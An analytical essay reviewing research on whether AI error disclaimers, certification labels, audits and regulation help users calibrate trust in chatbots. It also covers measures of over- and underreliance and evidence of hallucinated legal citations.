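A notice that is always displayed cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and the most direct test found no sign that it gets them to check more often. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases to diagnose, each deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses. After each choice, the students read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT. Half of them also saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

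Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that these students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it. People with no medical training may trust the advice more, which would leave more room for a warning to lower their trust. The margin of error was also wide, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial could not show whether students who kept their original diagnosis were right to do so.

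In the first of the German experiments in *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 508 members of the public read a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of them also read a warning that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Their existing attitude to chatbots mattered far more. About 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had taken in what they were told about the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not change the result.

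The answers about sunscreen were correct, however, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made participants doubt good information more. The null result is therefore not clearly a failure. The data are also from October 2023, when chatbots were much newer to most people.

In their second experiment, Greussing and colleagues attributed the same information to either a chatbot or a human scientist. The 1,059 participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average and the chatbot's at 5.11. The researchers had expected the reverse because of the machine heuristic, but participants thought the scientist was more objective. Naming the source therefore clearly affected reported trust, while a caution about the source's data had no effect.

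Spearing and colleagues tested warnings on false information. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone, and measured how far readers then agreed with its claims. Adding ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes after the article changed neither readers' agreement nor their trust in AI. A 174-word passage before the article, explaining why AI can be biased or invent things, lowered readers' trust in AI but not their agreement with the article.

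A second experiment repeated that result with a new article full of fabricated experts and statistics. This time some readers then saw a correction stating that fact-checkers had found several of the arguments misleading, and giving the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced their agreement with the article. Readers who got both the passage and the correction agreed with the article's claims hardly more than people who had never read it. General doubt about AI seems to have helped readers little until someone told them what was wrong with that particular article. But a correction requires someone to find the errors first, and nobody checks most chatbot answers before users read them.

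Some people may take a warning as a reason to trust the AI. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory survey of 52 people, one respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey found no significant difference between disclaimers in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top. But its measure was poor, because people who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, almost the same as those who saw one. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people answered questions about 15 invented medical chats. Disclaimers were associated with more interest in a second opinion in some chats but not in others. The chats also differed in accuracy and tone, so the disclaimers may not have caused the increased interest.

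### Warnings that worked

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), warnings reduced overreliance. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed signs of an invented disease by deciding whether they contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong for every sample of one type and right for all the others. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of the samples on which it was wrong. The figure was 20% among students who read that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 13% among those who read that it was wrong 20% of the time. The groups did equally well on the other samples, so the warning did not make people reject good advice.

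The two descriptions are equivalent, and the difference between 20% and 13% could be chance. The difference between 29% and 13% is less likely to be chance, but it was clear only in the later trials with the AI, by which time the uninformed students had come to follow the AI more. These students still followed it when it was wrong, even though they afterwards estimated its error rate at 22%, the closest of the three groups to the true figure of 17%.

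A general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes also helped. In a second experiment, people who read it were less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistake after the researchers took the AI away. But in a third experiment, people with both the AI and the warning made more errors than people who worked alone.

Participants in these experiments read the warning on a screen of its own just before they started, whereas a chatbot's notice appears in small type under hundreds of answers. More importantly, once the warning gave them a reason to check, they could do so by looking at the cells. The woman with the sore back can see only the answer, so a warning is useful to her mainly if it leads her to read the leaflet or ask the pharmacist. Even when people can check, the benefit is unreliable. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling some participants to stay sceptical and check each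 piece of AI advice improved their performance in only one of four experiments.

### Medical warnings inside the answer

A warning can also be part of the answer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025, and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to just under 1% for the 2025 models.

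Only one model represents 2022, and disclaimer rates differed widely between companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave disclaimers in 57% of its answers. Disclaimers were already rare in 2022 for questions about medication safety and drug interactions, at 0.3% of answers, compared with 81% for questions about mental health. The researchers used the models through a programming interface, which leaves out any notice that a company shows on its website or app.

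In July 2025, Reis and his co-workers put 227 real patients' questions to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional (Reis, 2026, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*). This result is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' finding that models have largely stopped stating that they are not doctors, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor. The questions in the two studies also differed, since all of Reis's patients had undiagnosed symptoms.

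Advice to see a doctor is more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the user something to do. All four models also recommended help more urgently when the symptoms were more serious. But two human raters had judged that about a third of the patients could safely wait or look after themselves, and most of the models usually told these patients to see a doctor too. Users who get this advice whatever they ask may learn to skip it. The advice also doesn't depend on whether the rest of the answer is right. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. The experiments on standing notices suggest that a disclaimer in every answer would achieve little, and that adapting it to the question is more promising.

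### Respect for users, or a way to blame them

Disclosure can be justified even if it never improves anyone's decisions, because people care about more than accuracy. A widow who gets a letter of condolence from her husband's employer may want to know whether a program wrote it, even if every word is true. A patient may accept advice from a model but object if it comes under a doctor's name. Anyone who hides AI use from such people decides for them that it doesn't matter. On this view, an AI label is like the word "gelatine" on a packet of sweets, which lets vegetarians act on their principles even though it doesn't make the sweets safer.

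On this view, the trust penalty is also no reason to withhold a label if Schilke and Reimann are right that people react to a lack of effort and authenticity, because the label then gives them information they want. The argument for labeling is strongest where people would otherwise assume that a human did the work. It is weak for a chatbot that nearly all users already know is AI, where respect would require telling them what they don't know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on philosophers who hold that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is concealed, and an AI label doesn't reveal that purpose. If a company instructs its chatbot to promote the company's products, users have a stronger claim to know that than to be told again that the chatbot is AI.

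Error warnings have a similar defence. A company that knows its model makes mistakes would mislead people by not telling them. A warning gives adults the chance to decide for themselves what risks to take, even if some ignore it.

Critics can reply that the notice mainly protects the company. The company asks users to check important information, but many use a chatbot because they cannot easily check it themselves. If the notice rarely changes what people do, its main effect is to shift blame for errors from the company to the user. The company gets this benefit without making the model more accurate, and it has little reason to adopt a more effective notice, because a warning that led people to check every answer would make the product less attractive.

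The reply is convincing when a company offers the notice instead of other protection, but it is not a good argument for removing the notice, which would leave users just as exposed and less well informed. A true statement about a model's limits also does not have to release the company from responsibility for the model's mistakes. Whether it does depends on the law and the company's terms, not on the notice's wording.

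A company that wanted to respect its users could tell them more than that its model "can make mistakes", which is true of every model and every pharmacist. It could say that the model got 15 in 100 test questions about drug interactions wrong, and link to an official leaflet on the drug in question. The woman with the sore back would then have an idea of the risk and somewhere to check. The company would also find it harder to use this statement against her later, because the statement would show that the company had known how often its model was wrong on questions like hers and had offered the model for them anyway.

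## Regulation, audits and certification labels

If a company says its chatbot got 15% of test questions about drug interactions wrong, users have only the company's word for it. An outside auditor could check the figure, and a regulator could fine the company if it were false. Few users would read the auditor's report, so the result would have to reach them in a simpler form, such as a label on the screen.

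### From documentation to a label

Oversight of an AI model could reach its users in four steps. First, the developer documents how it built and tested the model. Second, auditors study the documents, run their own tests and decide whether the model meets a standard. Third, if the model fails, an authority fines the developer, makes it fix the model or takes the model off the market. Fourth, models that pass carry a visible label, which is all that most users see of the process. Even if each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 66% of the time.

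*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023) describes two common kinds of documentation. A model card sets out a model's purpose, assumptions and performance, while a datasheet explains what is in the training data and how the developer collected it. Lay people often cannot access these documents and would struggle to understand them, but that matters little if experts read them. A bigger problem is that the developer writes them, and could report a model's excellent results on medical exams but leave out drug interactions without writing anything false.

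Auditors may work for the developer, a contractor or an independent body, and Scharowski and colleagues describe a dispute about which is best. External auditors may not get to see processes that a company treats as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see them, but companies typically don't publish internal audits, so the public cannot tell whether anyone acted on the findings. Audits are also expensive. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) points out that testing the most advanced models takes computing power and specialists that developers also want, so public bodies have to compete for both with the companies they inspect.

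Sanctions often come late because governments take time to draft and pass laws, and courts may then need years to interpret them. *The stuff we swim in* (Powers, Linnyk and colleagues) calls the delay between a technology and its regulation "law lag". It gives the example of the CumEx tax scandal, in which the authorities found the loopholes only when people were already exploiting them.

A label can also go out of date or cover something other than what users care about. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, developed the Digital Trust Label for digital services in general. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time, but a chatbot's provider may replace the underlying model far more often.

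### A Swiss label on six kinds of AI

Scharowski and colleagues used the Digital Trust Label to test how people respond to certification. When a company applies for the label, outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts then reviews the auditors' report, and the company has to correct any failings before it gets the label.

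The researchers surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in AI for each from 0 to 100. They then read about the label and rated the same two uses again, this time assuming the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Trust in certified AI for high-stakes uses was therefore still lower than trust in uncertified AI for low-stakes uses. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones.

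Some of the increase may not be due to the label. Every participant rated the scenarios both before and after reading about a label, so it was fairly obvious what the researchers expected. A comparison group that rated the scenarios twice without reading about a label would have shown how much this mattered.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people, several of whom noticed that the label did not cover how often the AI was right. One suggested requiring an AI to be correct 99% of the time rather than 80%. Some thought that a label without such a figure could lead to "blind trust". Their concern was reasonable, because reliability in this label includes keeping the service running, and a chatbot can do that while giving bad advice about ibuprofen. Only two of the 12 had understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers meant it.

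In the survey, 81% said they would rather use an AI with the label than one without it, but only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns. Many people evidently welcome a label even when it doesn't address their main worry, so a label's popularity is poor evidence of its usefulness.

### Traffic lights on fridges and voice assistants

The Swiss label only shows that a service has passed. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label with three levels. She showed 100 German speakers in Germany and Austria pictures of fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, each with the logo of an invented brand. Each participant saw 16 products, 12 of them with a traffic-light label. Red, yellow or green indicated how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Half of the products had an advertising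 slogan, which did not affect the results.

The better the label, the more participants trusted the product, accepted it and intended to use it. For trust, Pfeuffer reports a Bayes factor of about 7 × 10²³¹ in favour of an effect. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit with and without an effect, so the label's colour almost certainly mattered, but this figure does not measure how large the effect was. The label mattered more to people who generally trusted AI and to those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly. Both groups trusted products with green labels more than other participants did, and products with red labels less.

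Pfeuffer then showed participants pairs of labels and asked what percentage more they would pay for a product with the better one. Participants generally said they would pay more for a better label, but the increase was smaller for yellow over red than for green over yellow or green over red. They did not have to buy anything, so these answers may overstate what they would spend.

Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer regards this as a bias that leads people to trust bad products too much and good ones too little. A middling guess is reasonable when someone knows nothing about a product, but it creates a problem if labels are voluntary. A company whose product would get a red label does better by not applying, because buyers will then treat the product as if it had a yellow one. If all such companies do this, unlabelled products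 will be worse on average than buyers assume. This is a good argument for Pfeuffer's proposal to make graded labels compulsory.

Labels may also change how people see products that lack them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), published in *Psychology and Marketing*, reports three studies of simple certification labels. The labels increased trust in AI systems and people's intention to use them, but people who had seen certified systems trusted uncertified ones less. With a simple label, an uncertified system might have failed its assessment. Pfeuffer's participants had seen what failure looked like, so they could assume that an unlabelled product had not been assessed. The loss of trust helps users if uncertified systems are worse, but it is unfair to a small developer who has a good model and cannot afford an audit.

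The traffic light did not affect what people thought of the brand. Participants' ratings of the logos at the end were about 25 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. Pfeuffer's explanation is that each logo appeared with a label only once, while brands usually take on good or bad associations only after appearing with something several times. Participants may also have forgotten which of the 16 unfamiliar logos had come with which colour, because they did another task in between. Neither explanation would apply in the same way to a red light that appeared on ChatGPT every day.

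Findings on certification labels are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect and another suggesting that labels increase trust only up to a point.

Even where labels increase trust, these experiments cannot show that they improve people's judgement. Pfeuffer's products had no actual qualities, and she assigned the colours at random without explaining how they would be determined, yet participants believed them. An unearned green light would presumably have had the same effect, so whether a label improves judgement depends on who awards it and how.

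### Who awards the label

Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) had more mixed opinions. One wanted a central authority so that companies could not invent their own labels, while another cared only that the result was correct.

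An honest and competent company could in principle assess its own model as accurately as an outsider, but users cannot tell which companies are honest. By Spence's reasoning, they can infer little from a label that any company can award itself. An independent audit is harder to fake, provided that the auditor sometimes fails its clients, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

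Users need some reason to believe that a public regulator is doing its job. Alalawi and colleagues note that governments may hand enforcement to private audit firms, which have their own profits to consider. A public body also saves money by inspecting less.

### A game with users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, The Anh Han and colleagues studied this problem with evolutionary game theory. In this approach, people copy others in their position who are doing better instead of working out the best strategy in advance, so successful behaviour spreads.

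In the game, users decide whether to use an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. The table gives each player's payoff when the user uses the product. Most of the numbers come from the paper's simulations, but the loss of 2 from an unsafe product is only an example.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
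|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not enforce | −2 | 4 | 4 |

A sale is worth 4 to the developer, and making the product safe costs the developer 0.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding when the user adopts the product, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator another 0.5 and the developer 1.5. If the user rejects the product, all three earn nothing, but the developer and regulator still pay for any safety or enforcement work they have done.

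In this version, regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules, whatever developers do. Developers learn that nobody will punish them, so they save money by skipping safety measures. Users are worse off using the products, so they stop. Heavier fines make no difference, because regulators never impose them. If an unsafe product still gives users some benefit, they keep using it, but it stays unsafe.

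Alalawi and colleagues simulated paying regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations this produced a cycle. Once enforcement made developers comply, regulators had nobody to catch, so they stopped enforcing and unsafe products returned.

A change that worked better was to assume that users know which regulators enforce the rules and use AI only where the regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that doesn't enforce then gets 0 instead of 4, because nobody uses the products it oversees. One that enforces gets 3.5 as long as developers are safe. Developers also get more by being safe, 3.5 instead of 2.5.

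It follows from the paper's equations that trusting users, safe developers and diligent regulators can persist together if two conditions hold:

- The penalty for an unsafe product is greater than the cost of making it safe (u > c_P in the paper's symbols).
- The regulator's funding from adoption is greater than the cost of enforcement (b_R > c_R).

If both conditions hold, anyone who departs from this pattern does worse than the others in their group, so the departure does not spread. Both hold for the numbers in the table, since 1.5 and 4 are each greater than 0.5. If enforcement cost 5, as in another of the paper's simulations, a regulator would lose 1 by enforcing and the arrangement would collapse.

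These conditions allow a good situation to last, but they don't ensure that it arises. General distrust can also persist, because if nobody uses AI, a regulator gains nothing by enforcing the rules, and users then have no diligent regulator to trust.

The result also depends on users knowing which regulators are diligent. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could tell them. But a regulator that could appear diligent without doing the work would get a payoff of 4 instead of 3.5, so it has much the same incentive to fake its reputation as a developer has to fake a label. Linking a regulator's funding to how many people use AI could make this worse, because the regulator would then benefit from reassuring the public.

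### Trust as checking less often

In that game, trusting AI and using it are the same thing. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper by some of the same researchers, defines trust as checking less often, much as Ferrario and Loi did for medical AI. In its model, users deal with a developer repeatedly, and checking whether the product is safe slightly lowers their payoff each time. Some users always check, others never do, and some check every time until the product has been safe several times in a row, then only occasionally.

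Bashir and colleagues found that such a population tends to settle into one of three outcomes: developers make unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that everybody uses, or safe AI that everybody uses. The safe outcome arises when the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the extra cost of safety and occasional checks remain practical for users.

The researchers also ran simulations in which users and developers learned by trial and error. The penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, but developers still mostly made safe products when checking was free, because users who found a problem stopped using the product. Even a small share of users who checked occasionally greatly affected what unsafe developers earned. When each check cost half as much as the benefit of a safe product, users stopped checking and developers stopped making safe products.

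Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking easier, such as through accessible audits and standard documentation. This supports publishing audits even if most people never read them, because a few readers may be enough to keep developers careful. But a check in their simulations shows whether the developer is behaving safely, while a user who asks a pharmacist about a model's answer learns only whether that answer was right. An audit could tell the user more if someone they trust has read it.

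Neither paper tests its model against the behaviour of real users or regulators. The models are useful for finding out which assumptions a policy depends on, but less useful for predicting what will happen in a particular country.

### Why regulation alone may not be enough

Powers and colleagues, who again include Han, argue more broadly against relying on regulation. They say regulators and companies have their own goals, which may not match users' interests. This challenges the usual picture, in which people trust an AI system because they trust its maker and the regulator that certified it. Two members of the team had called this proxy trust in earlier work. Powers and colleagues accept that regulation works well where things change slowly, and cite a link between compulsory vehicle inspections and road safety. But AI changes much faster, which also favours large technology companies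 with the resources to stay ahead of the rules. Companies can also resort to ethics washing, which Powers and colleagues call bluewashing.

The paper uses equations from the physics of many interacting particles to describe influences on people's trust, such as culture, knowledge and technology. This is an analogy, and the paper presents no measurements to support it. Its practical proposals, which are easier to assess, are better public education about the uses and ethics of AI and a stronger role for universities and the press.

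Education would not enable the woman with the sore back to judge an answer about warfarin, and Knowles and Richards would say she shouldn't have to. But it might teach her to ask who has tested a chatbot and whether the tests covered medicine. Universities and journalists could also tell the public when a regulator is failing, which is the information users need in Alalawi and colleagues' game. The objection is therefore much stronger against regulation without outside scrutiny than against regulation in general.

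### Trust as a policy goal

In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis argues that the European Union's AI Act uses trustworthiness as a selling point without defining trust. Industry can take the word to mean technical robustness, while ethicists take it to mean respect for rights, so both can support the same law without agreeing on what the word means. He also finds the reasoning circular, since the EU in effect calls AI trustworthy because the EU regulates it.

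The Act's stated purposes include promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. A government that wants more people to use AI has a reason to call it safe, just as a provider does. O'Neill's objection to seeking more trust for its own sake applies here. If a certificate mainly serves to encourage adoption, its issuer will not want to refuse many applicants, so users will learn little from it.

Bareis also cites reports by campaign groups that technology firms spend more than €97 million a year lobbying EU institutions, and that three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists used to work for public bodies in the EU or its member states. He thinks users who feel the rules favour powerful interests may stop trusting those rules, and that such distrust can be a healthy check on government.

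Lobbying figures show that companies tried to influence the law, but not how well it will protect people. The Act's slogan may be vague, but the Act also contains many specific duties. Bareis's more serious criticism concerns how companies show that they have met those duties. High-risk systems, the most strictly regulated of those the Act allows, must go through a conformity assessment before sale, but some providers may carry it out themselves. He doubts that companies seeking profit will hold themselves to demanding standards. If they don't, the resulting mark will be worse than an ordinary self-awarded label, because the EU's authority will make people more likely to believe it.

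### What users could see in late 2026

Most of the duties that would give Europeans a meaningful sign had not yet begun to apply. The AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and the original timetable was for this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. The Act also has rules on labelling AI-generated content. People learn from these disclosures that they are dealing with AI, which most chatbot users already know, but not whether the AI is any good.

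The duties for high-risk systems, the part of the law that most resembles an audit, would give users more information, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment that postponed them took effect in July.

Certification may not help someone who asks a chatbot about her medicines. Powers and colleagues explain that most medical applications count as high-risk and must carry a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. Bareis reports that companies lobbied against classifying general-purpose AI, the kind behind most chatbots, as high-risk, and that lawmakers settled for transparency rules. An app sold for checking drug interactions would therefore probably need the mark, while a general chatbot that answers the same question probably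 would not. Users may not realise that nobody had to assess the chatbot for this purpose.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework by early November.

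American users could see two models disappear and come back, but they couldn't see the standard that a model has to meet. Some may have taken this as a sign that the government was watching closely. Others may have seen it as political interference, especially if they already distrusted the government. Trust in Chinese models also seems to depend partly on trust in the state.

### Oversight that nobody can see

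Secret testing can still protect people. If officials find that a model gives dangerous medical advice and the developer corrects it before release, the woman with the sore back is safer even though she never hears about it. But her trust does not depend on the testing, because she would trust the model just as much if the officials had found nothing or had stopped looking. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, such oversight makes the model more trustworthy without making her trust warranted.

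People may also trust oversight that does not exist. Pfeuffer cites surveys in which people often assumed that safeguards for trustworthy AI were already in place in areas such as healthcare and hiring. This is structural assurance that existing safeguards do not fully support. Where safeguards are invisible to users, people cannot tell when they are missing.

Secrecy may also weaken the oversight itself. If nobody can tell a diligent regulator from a lazy one, the situation matches the first version of Alalawi and colleagues' game, in which regulators gain nothing by enforcing the rules. Real officials may still be conscientious, but users would have no way to verify this.

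It would be enough for most users if people or organizations they already rely on, such as a medical journalist or a pharmacists' association, could examine the evidence and report what they found. They cannot do this when a government withholds the information from everyone. A government has good reasons to keep some of it secret, since the details of a test for dangerous abilities might help someone misuse a model. But a regulator could safely publish how many models it had tested and for what, how many had failed, and what happened to those that did. Users need the number of failures to interpret a pass, which would mean very little if no model had ever failed.

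## Overreliance and underreliance

A regulator that published how many models had failed its tests would help people choose a model, but they would still have to decide whether to rely on each answer. They can follow a bad answer (overreliance) or reject a good one (underreliance). Reducing one error often increases the other, so researchers measure them separately.

### Two measures of reliance

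People may give the same answer as a model without relying on it, because they may already have known the answer. To check for reliance, researchers have participants answer a question, see the model's answer, and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this procedure in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* to define two measures, both of which exclude questions where the participant's first answer matched the model's.

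- Relative AI reliance covers the questions that the participant first got wrong and the model got right. It is the share of these on which she switched to the model's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers the questions that she first got right and the model got wrong. It is the share of these on which she kept her own answer.

Suppose a user and a model each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines. Working separately, the user gets 50 right and the model gets 70. The table shows how their answers overlap and what the user does after seeing the model's answers.

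| Before she sees the model's answer | Questions | What she then does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 30 | Keeps her answer | 30 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Only the model is right | 40 | Switches on 32 | 32 |
| Only the user is right | 20 | Resists on 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 67 |

Her relative AI reliance is 80% (32 out of 40) and her relative self-reliance is 25% (5 out of 20). She scores 67, which is 17 more than she would have scored alone but three fewer than if she had copied every answer from the model. If she had always known whether to believe herself or the model, she would have scored 90. She rejected eight good corrections, so she needed to resist at least nine bad ones to do better than the model.

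Her main problem is that she can hardly tell good corrections from bad ones. She changed her answer in 80% of the disagreements where the model was right and 75% of those where she was right. If she had changed the same number of answers, choosing at random among the disagreements, her expected score would have been about 66.

A more stubborn user could also score 67 by switching on 20 of the 40 questions and resisting on 17 of the 20. He is much better at telling good advice from bad, but wastes this skill by switching too rarely. The final score doesn't show that these two users need opposite guidance.

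Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Another ten only counted how often people followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. By that count, the user in the table followed the model on 25 of the 30 questions it got wrong. This exaggerates the model's influence, because on ten of those 25 she had made the same mistake before seeing its answer.

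Schemmer and colleagues set a high standard for appropriate reliance by requiring the person and the model together to do better than either would alone. They accept that this is possible only if users can detect some of the model's errors. Users who can't will do best by always following whichever is more accurate, themselves or the model. The woman with the sore back is close to this position, so choosing a good source will help her more than studying the answer.

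In an experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them for each correct decision. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model classified half of them correctly. Participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the model's correct advice 30% of the time, and those whose first answer was right resisted its wrong advice 72% of the time.

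Participants followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they seem to have been reluctant to change their minds whatever the advice was. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72% of wrong advice that participants rejected as a sign that people could recognise it. When the model also highlighted the words behind its verdict, participants followed 39% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. This suggests slightly better judgement, though the increase from 30% to 39% was on the border of statistical significance.

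### Stated trust and checking

The highlighting seems to have changed what people did, but not how much they said they trusted the model. The average trust rating was 4.4 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it.

Other research has found only a loose link between how much people say they rely on AI and how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions said they relied on the system less. Looking at evidence may make people more cautious, or cautious people may look at more of it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite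 having reservations about the system.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, reports that 20% of people across all the countries surveyed trusted news from AI chatbots. The figure was 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may avoid them.

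The chapter also reports that 4% of people always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 countries, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. About four in nine of those users therefore say they always or often click through. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

Users report much more checking than the headline figure suggests, though they may overstate how often they do it. They also click for reasons other than checking. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% said they wanted more detail, although they were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news. The survey also doesn't show whether the users who trust chatbots are the ones who click. Some people use the chatbot itself to check, with 33% of users saying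 they ask one to assess whether a news source is reliable.

People who check an AI's work may still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, which sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Asking people whether they check, or even watching them do it, can therefore overstate how well they catch errors.

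### How users respond to hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, how they deal with hallucinations. Five had never used a chatbot and dropped out of most questions. Of the rest, 68% had noticed a hallucination and 14% were unsure whether they had.

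In the survey, 49% of participants said hallucinations had not changed their trust in chatbots, 20% said they trusted chatbots slightly less, and 31% said much less. Some people in the last group had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, so the 31% partly reflects the effect of the survey itself. One of these participants wrote that every answer AI had ever given her now made her feel insecure.

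In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some who claimed to verify everything also described summaries they had accepted without question. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. The two surveys differ in wording and in whom they asked. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so their participants may be more careful than most people, or more eager to appear careful.

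Some selective checkers said they check when a mistake would matter. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote, adding that the figure fell to 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Others said they check when an answer seems strange. Ryser and colleagues recommend both habits, and suggest relying on intuition especially when people can't verify an answer.

Checking answers according to the stakes is safer, because it doesn't require the user to notice anything wrong. A person who checks only strange answers will catch an obviously wrong date but miss a plausible mistake about a drug. She may conclude that her intuition works well, because she remembers the errors she caught and never learns of the others. Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that intuition can create unwarranted confidence.

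### Invented citations in court

The clearest evidence of overreliance outside the laboratory comes from court filings, because judges and opposing lawyers check them and courts publish the results. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

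The database contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712, about 90% of them from 2025.

The problem may now have peaked. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, but part of it may come from delays in finding cases. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than Bloomberg Government reported at the end of December. Charlotin evidently found many of those older cases after December, so the recent figures will probably rise too.

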